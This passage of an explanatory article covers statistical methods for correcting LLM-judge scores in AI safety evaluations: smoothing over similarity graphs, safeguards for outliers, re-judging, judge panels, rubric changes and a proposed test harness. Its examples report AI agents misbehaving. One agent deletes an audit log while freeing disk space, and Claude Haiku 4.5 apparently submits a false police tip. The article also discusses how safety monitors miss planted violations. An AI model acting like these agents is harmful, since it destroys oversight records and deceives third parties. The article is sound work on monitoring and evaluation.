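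A team comparing models should check the judge separately on each one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by the share of correct answers they accept minus the share of incorrect answers they accept. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that accepts both equally often scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's human labels to correct both models' results can reverse their ranking, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons it did so with high apparent confidence.

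None of these corrections works well for very rare failures. If one transcript in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. From such a sample, the team could still estimate how often the judge raises false alarms, but not how often it misses real failures.

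## How can the graph be used without losing the outliers?

A team can keep the similarity graph and still limit how much it distorts outliers' scores. In the ten disk-space runs, the judge gave a 9 to the run that deleted the audit log and a 1 to each of the other nine. Plain smoothing with λ = 0.5 lowered the 9 to 3.0. The table shows the same scores under five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Outlier | Other nine | Main cost |
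|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.67 | The only alarm disappears |
| One-point cap on movement | 8.0 | 1.67 | Large mistakes stay large |
| Keep the higher score | 9.0 | 1.67 | False alarms stay and new ones can appear |
| Penalise absolute differences | 6.75 | 1.25 | A large group can still erase the outlier |
| Cut links on recorded facts | 9.0 | 1.0 | Misses any difference that nobody recorded |
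| Review the disagreements | 9.0 until someone reads it | 1.0 | Takes people's time |

The first three safeguards use only the scores and the links, so they would protect a mistaken 9 just as well as a correct one. Cutting links and reviewing transcripts bring in new information, so they can treat the two cases differently.

### A cap on movement

The simplest safeguard is to limit how far smoothing can move a score from its raw value. With a cap of one point, the outlier falls only from 9 to 8. The other nine still rise from 1 to 1.67, because that change is below the cap.

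The statisticians Efron and Morris proposed caps of this kind in 1971 and 1972, under the name "limited translation estimators". Methods that pull many noisy measurements towards a common average reduce the total error, but they can be badly wrong about anything that really is far from the average. Efron and Morris were trying to fix this weakness.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, illustrate this with baseball. They used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Pulling every average about 79% of the way towards the group's mean cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. But they had deliberately included an exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente, who started with .400 and went on to hit .346. The method predicted .290 for him. When they limited how far any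 average could move to 0.68 standard deviations of a player's random variation, the prediction was .351.

A cap works because it limits the worst case. When a measurement is far from the others, the capped estimate is just the raw value moved by the cap c. If the random error has variance σ², the expected squared error is then

σ² + c²

however exceptional the true value is. For c = 0.68σ this is about 1.46σ². Without a cap, the error keeps growing with the distance from the average. In the baseball example, the cap reduced the largest possible expected error for one player from 4.60 times that of the raw average to 1.52 times, and kept 80% of the expected overall gain.

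The cap also does harm when the raw value is wrong. Thurman Munson batted .178 at the start of the season and .316 afterwards. The uncapped method predicted .244, which was already the largest error in the group, and the cap lowered the prediction to .218.

For an LLM judge, it makes sense to set the cap in proportion to the judge's random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a cap of 0.68 standard deviations is about one point. With an alarm threshold of 5, a raw score of 6 or more always keeps its alarm and a raw score below 4 never gains one, so smoothing can change the outcome only in borderline cases. A judge that mostly gives scores near 0 or 10, like one of the evaluators in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, would have few such cases, so capped smoothing would leave nearly all of its mistakes uncorrected.

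With the cap, smoothing also no longer preserves the group's average. In the disk-space test, the average rises from 1.8 to 2.3 because the nine low scores rise by the full amount but the outlier falls by 1 point instead of 6. The average rises further if a program builds the cap into the minimisation instead of applying it afterwards. The outlier stays at 8 while the program adjusts the other scores, so the outlier pulls them up to their limit of 2.

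### Keeping the higher score

A one-sided rule takes whichever is higher, the raw score or the smoothed score:

final score = max(yᵢ, fᵢ)

The outlier keeps its 9 and the others rise to 1.67. Smoothing can then add alarms but never remove one, which suits an evaluation where a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm.

The alarms that smoothing adds are sometimes useful. If seven of ten linked runs score 9 and three score 1, smoothing raises the three to 5.67. The judge may have missed the same failure in those three runs, but the model may just as well have behaved, so a person should check them.

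The obvious drawback is that the rule doesn't remove false alarms, even though many teams would want smoothing for that purpose. It also biases scores upwards. Suppose ten runs all deserve the same score and the judge's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2. Raw scores that are too high stay the same, while those that are too low move up towards the mean. With λ = 0.5, this raises the group's average by about 0.6 points, even though the judge has no bias.

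The rule also distorts comparisons between models. In the earlier example with ten runs from each of two versions, the old version scored 2 and the new one 4. If the graph links all twenty runs, the rule leaves the new version at 4 but raises the old one to 2.91, which removes almost half of the difference. A team that uses this rule to raise alarms should calculate its averages and failure rates from the raw scores.

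### Penalising absolute differences

Plain smoothing is hard on outliers partly because it squares the gaps between neighbours. Replacing the squares with absolute values gives the objective

Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σ |fᵢ − fⱼ|

where the second sum covers each linked pair once. Wang, Sharpnack and colleagues (2014), in *Trend Filtering on Graphs*, study a family of methods of which this is the simplest member.

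For the disk-space test, let a be the outlier's new score and b the score of the other nine. Nine links join the outlier to the rest, so the objective is

(a − 9)² + 9(b − 1)² + 9λ(a − b)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = 9 − 4.5λ and b = 1 + λ/2. At λ = 0.5, a is 6.75 and b is 1.25, and the alarm still goes off.

The pull on an outlier no longer depends on the size of the gap. A lone high score among n − 1 identical ones falls by λ(n − 1)/2 whether it starts 4 points above them or 8. If the gap is no larger than λn/2, it closes completely and every score becomes the group mean. With ten runs and λ = 0.5, gaps of up to 2.5 points vanish and larger ones shrink by 2.5 points. A lone 7 among 1s would fall to 4.75 and stop triggering an alarm, so only the more extreme outliers are protected.

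The 6.75 isn't fairly comparable with the 3.0 from plain smoothing, because λ doesn't mean the same thing in the two objectives. Plain smoothing would also give 6.75 if λ were about 0.045. (Conventions also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues put ½ in front of the first term, so a λ of 0.5 here is 0.25 in their formula.) A fairer test is to set both methods so that they lower the 9 to 6.75, then compare what they do to small differences, which are more likely to be noise. At those settings, plain smoothing would shrink a 2-point gap only to about 1.4 points, whereas the absolute version would remove it.

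Group size is still a problem. With 18 runs the outlier's score falls to 4.75, and with 32 or more it merges completely with the others, which never happens in plain smoothing at a finite λ. Dividing the link weights by the number of neighbours limits the fall to 0.25, which leaves the outlier at 8.75 in a group of any size.

Wang and colleagues tested a variant on taxi journeys in Manhattan during the 2011 Pride parade, when police closed the route to traffic. They compared pick-ups and drop-offs around 3,874 road junctions with the usual number. The absolute penalty kept the unusual values close to the parade route, while the squared penalty spread them into distant parts of the city. This result is encouraging, but a closed route affects many neighbouring junctions, so it is more like a cluster of dangerous runs than a single one.

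The simplest version did worse than the squared penalty at filling in missing labels. On 11 public datasets with five known labels per class, its error rate was significantly higher than the squared penalty's on four and significantly lower on two. On a breast cancer dataset it got 50.0% of labels wrong, compared with 6.4% for the squared penalty. It may do better at correcting scores, since every transcript then starts with a score, but these results are a reason to test it before relying on it.

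*Vector-Valued Graph Trend Filtering with Non-Convex Penalties* (2019) uses penalties that grow more slowly as the gap between two scores widens. Suppose the penalty for a pair stops growing once their scores differ by 3 points. In the disk-space test, the best solution then leaves the outlier at exactly 9 and the others at 1, and still merges scores that are 2 points apart. But with 50 runs and undivided link weights, the same penalty would merge the outlier with the rest. Such objectives can also have several local minima, so a program may return different scores depending on where it starts.

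### Cutting links on recorded facts

The fourth safeguard removes some links from the graph before smoothing. A program compares facts about each pair of linked transcripts, such as which tool calls ran or whether the model refused, and removes the link if they differ. The run that deleted the audit log then has no neighbours and keeps its 9, while the other nine stay at 1. If the judge had mistakenly given a 9 to a run that did nothing unusual, no recorded fact would differ, so the links would stay and smoothing would lower the score to 3.0.

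The program has to cut every link, because the dangerous run's score falls from 9 to 6.56 if even one link to a harmless run remains.

The harder problem is deciding what to record. Recording only whether the assistant ran a delete command would not help here, because all ten runs deleted temporary files. The record must include what the command deleted. But if it includes the full text of every command, trivial differences such as the name of a temporary file will separate runs that deserve the same score. Each extra fact can also split a group, and ten yes-or-no facts allow up to 1,024 groups. If the judge's errors are independent, dividing ten runs into two groups of five raises the typical error of a group's average from 0.32σ to 0.45σ.

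Some of the facts used to cut links are more reliable than others. A log of tool calls is exact, but detecting a refusal usually requires another model, which can also make mistakes. The judge's own safety score should not be one of these facts, because cutting links wherever scores differ would leave nothing to smooth.

Teams can test their link-cutting rules on pairs of texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes six datasets made up of such pairs, on subjects including jailbreaks, policy violations and general harm. A team could make similar pairs from its own transcripts, run its rule on them and count how many pairs remain linked.

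Even a rule that passes this test protects only against differences that someone thought of. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a team had recorded only which form fields the model filled in, that run would have looked the same as one with an ordinary contact form. Recording the website's address would have distinguished the two, but a team might have no reason to do that until something had gone wrong.

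### Reviewing the disagreements

The last safeguard leaves the raw scores alone. The team still calculates smoothed scores, but uses them only to find transcripts that disagree with their neighbours, and a person decides who is right. The size of the disagreement for transcript i is

yᵢ − fᵢ

The raw score minus the smoothed score is 9 − 3.0 = 6.0 for the outlier and −0.67 for each of the other nine, so the outlier goes to the top of the list. Here the drop from 9 to 3.0 brings the run to someone's attention, but it would be a serious failure if 3.0 were the final score.

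A positive gap marks a high score among low ones, which may be an isolated failure or a false alarm. A negative gap marks a low score among high ones, which may be a failure that the judge missed. In the group with seven 9s and three 1s, the gaps are 2.0 for the 9s and −4.67 for the 1s, so the three 1s come first.

The graph can also make the review quicker. Instead of reading all 100 messages, the reviewer can compare the run with its closest neighbour, and the extra command should stand out. Hiding the neighbours' scores at this stage would be sensible, since seeing nine 1s could sway the reviewer.

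Once a reviewer confirms that a run is a real exception, the team should cut its links in the graph before smoothing again. If the team instead keeps the links and holds the confirmed 9 fixed as an anchor, smoothing raises the other nine runs from 1 to 3.67 at λ = 0.5, and to the alarm threshold of 5 at λ = 1.

### Finding label errors from neighbours

Researchers who clean training data have used disagreement between neighbours in this way for years. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, describe two methods. The first takes a vote among an item's nearest neighbours and flags the item if its label differs from the winner. The second ranks items by the score

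(share of neighbours with the item's label) / √(sum of the squared shares of all labels)

and flags those with the lowest scores. If the nine low runs in the disk-space test have the label "safe" and the tenth has "unsafe", the tenth scores 0 and each of the others about 0.99.

The ranking method also needs to know how many items to flag, and it estimates this from how often neighbours disagree. In the simplest case, two neighbours deserve the same label and each has an independent chance e of a wrong one. Their labels then differ with probability

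2e(1 − e)

If 18% of neighbouring pairs disagree, the error rate e is 10%. The full method uses groups of three neighbours to estimate a separate error rate for each direction. Both calculations underestimate the error rates if neighbours share the same errors.

Zhu, Dong and Liu make the same assumption that underlies score smoothing, that near neighbours very probably deserve the same label. It does less harm here because, when it is wrong, a reviewer wastes time but no failure is erased, as long as the program can't change labels on its own.

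Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, applied the ranking method to 11 datasets of online comments and chatbot conversations labelled for safety. The method flagged an average of 6.16% of the labels as possibly wrong. People did not check all of these, so the figure is not a measured error rate.

Some of the flagged labels were clearly wrong, in both directions. A conversation in which an assistant explained how to drug someone at a bar was labeled "harmless", while a comment that only called an analogy "silly and flawed" was labeled "toxic". In a separate check, people settled the disputed labels in a sample of 2,000 comments, half of them flagged. A classifier trained on the method's corrected labels agreed with the resulting labels better than one trained on the original labels. It scored 53.9%, compared with 47.3%, on a measure that combines precision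 and the share of toxic comments found.

Other flags came from how the researchers prepared the data. The dataset with the most flags, at 15.1%, originally contained pairs of conversations, with a label for the less harmful of the two. Splitting the pairs gave the less harmful conversation the label "harmless" even when both were harmful. When the researchers kept the pairs together, the method disputed only 5.4% of them. They warn that using their software to change correct labels would add errors. The many wrong corrections in *Where LLM Annotators Fail* are another reason to let a person decide.

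Ranking items for review seems to save effort. In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023), experts compared the 50 most suspicious images with 50 random ones and confirmed significantly more problems among the suspicious images in nine of twelve tasks. But the choice of encoder matters. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) found that the method of Zhu, Dong and Liu is sensitive to the features and the distance measure. The ranking version of that method worked best when the errors were random.

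A review queue based on the judge's own scores can't find errors that the judge repeats across similar runs, because the scores for those runs agree. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) instead compares each item with its nearest neighbours in a small separate dataset and checks how often the item's label occurs among them. If people had scored that dataset, the check would flag ten dangerous runs that the judge had all given a 2 when people had given similar runs an 8.

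Random checks can catch errors that no ranking would find. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of LLM judges, people worked through a shuffled queue of cases and had settled 88 by the time of submission. Wherever reviewers stop in a shuffled queue, the cases they have finished are a random sample of the whole queue. The top of a list sorted by disagreement isn't a random sample, so a team can't use it to estimate how often the judge is wrong. It would be better to review some transcripts from the top of the sorted list and some chosen at random.

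A model can also pick out suspect cases for people to settle without using a graph. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used a language model's disagreement with existing labels to find suspect cases, and experts then chose the correct label. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a model reviewed the first 100 questions of a school maths benchmark, and people who inspected the questions found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the grading rather than the questions themselves. A safety team that reviews its outliers may likewise find that many share one cause, and fixing that cause is better than correcting the scores one by one.

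### Keeping both scores

Whichever safeguard a team chooses, it should store the raw and smoothed scores separately and publish both. If it published only the smoothed scores from the disk-space test, readers would see a highest score of 3.0 and have no reason to suspect that the judge had given one run a 9. Efron and Morris printed each player's raw average beside the adjusted ones, so readers can see how much the method changed Clemente's average.

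Raw scores also help reveal software faults. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a judge whose first 200 verdicts included 190 "CORRECT" and no "INCORRECT". That was impossible, because the researchers had read wrong answers themselves. The program that parsed the verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT". The researchers had saved the transcripts, so they could fix the program and regrade everything within minutes.

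Smoothing could hide a similar fault. Suppose a program reads only the first digit of each score, turning every 10 into a 1. In the raw scores, the absence of 10s would be a clue. After smoothing, most scores are decimals such as 1.67 or 4.3, and nobody would notice that the 10s are missing.

A team should publish both sets of scores, the settings behind them, and separate counts of the alarms that smoothing removed and added. The total number of alarms would not change if smoothing removed five real alarms and added five false ones. Publishing the links and scores lets outsiders repeat the calculation with a different λ without access to the transcripts, which may contain dangerous material.

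A developer who keeps both raw and smoothed scores could quote whichever set looks better, so the team should decide before the evaluation which score to use for each purpose. Raw scores are safer for alarms and failure rates, and smoothed scores can set the order in which people read the transcripts.

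## When is it better to judge again or fix the rubric, and how can one test this?

Smoothing changes a transcript's score without rereading it. The tenth disk-space run may contain an extra command even though the other nine are harmless, and the judge can check for one by reading the tenth transcript again.

Suppose a team has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 (0.1%) are dangerous. The judge flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the rest, which gives 90 dangerous and 1,998 harmless transcripts, so about 4% of the flagged transcripts are dangerous. If the team runs the judge again on only the flagged transcripts and its errors are independent, it flags 81 dangerous and 40 harmless ones, so about 67% of the transcripts flagged twice are dangerous. After a third run, 73 dangerous transcripts and about one harmless one remain, so about 99% of the transcripts flagged three times are dangerous.

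Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.02, or 45, so after k alarms the odds are

(1/999) × 45ᵏ

All this takes about 2,200 extra readings, which adds only 2% to the cost of reading everything once.

Requiring three alarms, though, raises the number of dangerous transcripts missed from 10 to 27. A better rule is to keep an alarm if at least one of two further readings also results in an alarm. With that rule, 89 dangerous transcripts are still flagged, along with 79 false alarms.

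A transcript that the judge flags once and then passes on a second reading can still be dangerous. Nine of the 1,967 such transcripts are, which is nearly five times the rate in the whole collection. At the costs assumed earlier for a missed failure and a human check, all 1,967 are worth checking. Second readings are therefore more useful for deciding which transcripts people should read first than for ruling transcripts out.

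### When the judge repeats its mistakes

These figures depend on independent errors. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless transcripts, and its errors on two readings of the same transcript have a correlation of ρ, a false alarm repeats with probability

f + ρ(1 − f)

With f = 2% and ρ = 0.5, that is 51% instead of 2%. The table shows how often alarms are right if the same correlation applies to dangerous and harmless transcripts.

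| Correlation between readings (ρ) | One alarm | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 67% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 26% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 6% | 7% |

The last column uses the beta-binomial model, which assumes that each transcript has its own chance of being misjudged. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this model on repeated votes from single judges. On LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of paired answers, the predicted accuracy of the majority vote was typically off by 7.8 percentage points when votes were treated as independent, and by 0.8 points when the model allowed for correlation. The correlations between votes were 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges.

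LLMBar isn't a safety test, and its traps probably make repeated mistakes more likely. But if a safety judge's readings were even half as correlated as Qwen3's, a second alarm from the same judge would add little evidence.

In that case a different judge is more useful, even if it is less accurate. Suppose the second judge catches only 70% of dangerous transcripts and flags 10% of harmless ones, but its errors are independent of the first judge's. When both judges flag a transcript, they would be right about 24% of the time, compared with 6% when a better judge with ρ = 0.7 flags it twice. The weaker judge would also miss 27 of the 90 dangerous transcripts, which is another reason not to let it dismiss alarms on its own.

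### Panels of judges

Judges with independent errors are hard to find. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two replies. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula for averaging correlated errors, their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. The majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average individual judge.

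Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve this. On RewardBench, a more general set of comparisons, errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the majority's accuracy on the safety pairs from 67.3% to 71.3%. But on RewardBench, the three frontier models were more accurate alone (93.3%) than the mixed panel (91.5%).

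Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had labelled. The best single judge beat the panel on two of three datasets and tied with it on the third. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A team that uses a panel like CAISI's, which averages three models' scores, should therefore not treat three low scores as proof that a transcript is safe.

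Sometimes fixed rules work better than any LLM judge. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations even though it had every tool call and the source code of the official grader. When it was also given the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The official grader caught them with fixed rules that check the contents of tool calls. For a deleted audit log, a one-line rule may be more reliable than an LLM judge, however many times the judge is run. People are still needed to catch dangers that no rule describes.

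### Fixing the rubric

A change to the rubric affects every transcript, so it can correct a shared error that neither smoothing nor judging again would remove. The change may be very simple. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted one-step faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and measured how much more often a judge flagged the faulty runs than the original clean runs. For faults that left the final reply unchanged, the difference was 69 percentage points when the judge saw every step but was asked to assess only the reply. When the judge was asked to check each step, the difference was 100 points, meaning that it flagged every faulty run and no clean ones.

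More elaborate instructions can also do harm. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, compared five ways of instructing LLM judges on four collections of expert-graded work and found that the simplest succeeded most consistently. This "single rubric" method puts the instructions, scoring scale and response into one prompt and asks for a score. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline graders.

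The safety part of the study used 596 responses from HarmBench. Three people had each scored every response 0 or 1, and the researchers summed these into a human score from 0 to 3. The table shows the average distance from the human score as a percentage of the scale.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 9.8% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Rubric split into weighted criteria | 23.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% |
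| Rubric rewritten by a model | 43.6% | 43.6% | 52.4% |
| Prompt tuned automatically on synthetic examples | 46.9% | 11.6% | 13.8% |

With the single rubric, all five models in the study had errors on HarmBench 21 to 25 points lower than the baseline's. The baseline was an older model, Prometheus, using the same rubric, so that gap shows the advantage of stronger models. Comparing methods within one model tests the instructions better. With GPT-4.1, all three alternatives to the single rubric at least doubled the error.

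The rewritten rubric produced almost exactly the same error, about 43.6%, in four of the five models. Perhaps it led them to give nearly every response the same score, which would make them very consistent but useless as judges. A team that rewrites its rubric should compare scores from both the old and new versions with human scores before using the new one. It should count missed dangers separately, because the RAND study reports only average error.

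Dev and colleagues also estimate that GPT-4.1 costs less than a thousandth as much as non-expert human graders and is at least as accurate. They tested this with only three people on essays and three on biology questions, and did not test it on HarmBench. Their estimate is a good reason to use LLM judges for extra judgments, but weak evidence that they can replace people on difficult safety cases.

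### Showing the judge two transcripts

If two near-duplicates have very different scores, a program can mark the differences and show the judge both. The judge then has to decide whether a few marked lines matter, instead of searching 100 messages for a deleted log. No published study appears to have tested showing a judge both near-duplicates with the differences marked.

Judges have trouble comparing transcripts when the differences aren't marked. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes "argument blindness", in which a judge comparing two agent runs fails to notice that one of them passes the wrong values to a tool. A command that deletes the audit log instead of a temporary file is an example of this kind of difference, so marking the differences should help. The order of the transcripts can also affect the verdict. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges that Yang and colleagues tested, changed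 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the two answers, so a team should run each comparison in both orders.

Contrast between the two transcripts may also affect the score. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide borderline refund, warranty and claim requests, each shown beside three near-copies without recorded decisions. In six Claude and GPT models, approval rates were 13 to 41 percentage points lower when the near-copies had a strong case for approval than when they had a weak one. In one example, a flat whose hot water ran out after ten minutes seemed acceptable beside flats with no hot water.

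A moderately dangerous run might look harmless to a judge that compares it with a much worse one. A comparison also can't reveal a danger that both transcripts share. It may be safer to ask the judge only whether the marked differences should change the score, and to get the score itself from a separate reading.

### Showing the judge similar human-graded cases

Human-checked scores can guide the judge without changing any score directly. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this for agent safety. It groups past transcripts by content, setting, type of risk and behaviour, and picks a representative case from each group. People have already labelled these cases safe or unsafe, and a language model explains each label. For each new transcript, the system finds the three most similar cases and puts them in the judge's prompt with their explanations.

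On 1,476 records of agent behaviour, excluding those used as examples, the system raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's accuracy from 67.8% to 90.9%. On R-Judge, an older test, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 96.1%, about the same as a single human annotator's average of 95.7%. When the researchers removed parts of the system, accuracy on R-Judge was 83.3% with similar cases but no explanations, and 82.8% with random cases and explanations, so nearly all the benefit came from combining similar cases with explanations.

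The examples came from the same datasets as the test cases, so the judge may partly have learned those annotators' conventions. That is useful within one evaluation, but the examples might help less with a new kind of test.

Showing the judge similar cases with human labels differs from label propagation because the judge still reads the new transcript and can notice what is different about it. But the judge can also copy a wrong label. When Yao and colleagues changed the recorded decisions on three near-copies from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39.1 percentage points. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect but did not remove it. When the cases were less similar, the effect was 6.3 points and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

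The danger is therefore greatest with near-duplicates, which are common in evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no clear tendency to follow the labels, so a stronger judge may reduce the risk. The cases were close calls about refunds and claims, and the effect on clear safety failures could be smaller.

### Estimating the judge's bias openly

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute propose a statistical model of the judge. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, assume that each response has a position on a hidden continuous scale, and that cutpoints divide this scale into the scores a grader can give. In a simple version, the position is

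φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

where "grader" is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for a person, and "model" is +1 or −1 depending on which of two models wrote the response. The chance of a score of j or lower follows from

log-odds(score ≤ j) = cⱼ − φ

where cⱼ is the cutpoint above score j.

Suppose we leave out the model term and set the cutpoint between 4 and 5 to 1, β₀ to 0.5 and β₁ to −0.5. For a human grader, φ is 1, so a response reaches the alarm threshold of 5 half the time. For the judge, φ is 0, and the same response reaches 5 only 27% of the time. The judge is too lenient, and the team can use the difference between these rates to measure by how much.

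The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each bias instead of a single number. Researchers can add terms to test whether a judge favours its own model family or longer answers, or treats particular questions differently. The method also separates noise from systematic disagreement. In one example, human and LLM graders seem to disagree badly, with a Krippendorff's alpha below zero. Agreement is much higher after adjusting for each grader's general leniency, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in how leniently they graded.

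All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it would correct a real safety judge. The method also needs human scores, and it can correct only the biases that someone has included in the model. If the judge overlooks deleted logs and the model has no term for them, the adjusted score will still be too low. The method's advantage over smoothing is that every adjustment has a stated reason that an outsider can check.

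### A proposed test

No published study appears to have compared smoothing with judging again on safety transcripts, so the design described here is a proposal.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a library, released by RAND, that does part of this work. It rewrites responses to reverse the correct verdict, paraphrases them, changes their layout and repeats them unchanged. It can also edit an agent's transcript to plant a violation. In a small trial with 16 planted violations, three judges each missed two and Claude Opus 4.5 missed five. The best panel of three judges did no better than the best single judge.

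A team could build a test of smoothing in four steps:

1. Take 200 transcripts that people have confirmed to be safe and make ten versions of each, changing only the wording, layout, usernames and similar details.
2. Add one dangerous step, such as deleting an audit log, to a single version in 100 of the groups. In 20 other groups, add it to nine of the ten versions. Leave the last 80 groups harmless.
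3. Have two people score every planted version, its safe original and a random sample of the harmless versions, without knowing which is which. A third person settles disagreements.
4. Build the similarity graph from the text alone, as in a real evaluation, without telling the program which versions belong together.

The 20 groups with nine dangerous versions make the test fair to smoothing, which may correct the score if the judge misses one of the nine. Only half of the planted steps should be visible in the agent's final reply, because a judge may rely too much on that reply. People should check every edit for realism. In the RAND trial, people had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mainly because the editing model's safeguards interfered. The harmless versions should go through the same editing process, so that the judge can't recognise the dangerous ones by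 traces of editing.

Every method should cost the same. With enough money for 4,000 readings of the 2,000 transcripts, the comparison could look like this:

| Method | Use of the budget |
|---|---|
| Raw | Average two readings of every transcript |
| Smoothed | Smooth the same averages with λ = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Same judge again | Read everything once, then spend the rest on alarms and on scores that differ most from their neighbours' |
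| Different judge | As above, but buy the extra readings from another model |

In a fully linked group of ten with weights of 1, those values of λ keep 91%, 67%, 50% and 17% of each difference between scores. Dividing the link weights by the number of neighbours changes the strength of the smoothing, so the team should try that too.

Consistency is how often two harmless versions in the same group get the same verdict. The team should report missed dangers separately for the single dangerous versions and for the groups of nine. It should also report Mohammadi's measure, which is the share of dangerous versions flagged minus the share of their safe originals flagged. A judge that flagged everything would be perfectly consistent and miss nothing, but it would score zero on this measure.

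Even if a method catches all 100 single dangerous versions, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. About 14% of the test transcripts are dangerous, far more than in most evaluations, so the share of alarms that are correct won't carry over. To estimate that share for a realistic rate of danger, the team can use the odds formula above with k = 1, replacing 1/999 with the realistic odds of danger and 45 with the share of dangerous versions flagged divided by the share of harmless ones flagged. Planted steps cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, so the team should add real failures from earlier evaluations if it has any.

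The team should decide what counts as success before seeing the results. A reasonable standard is that, at some λ, the smoothed scores are more consistent than the raw averages and miss no more of the single dangerous versions than judging again does for the same money. The team should choose λ on half of the groups and report the result on the other half.
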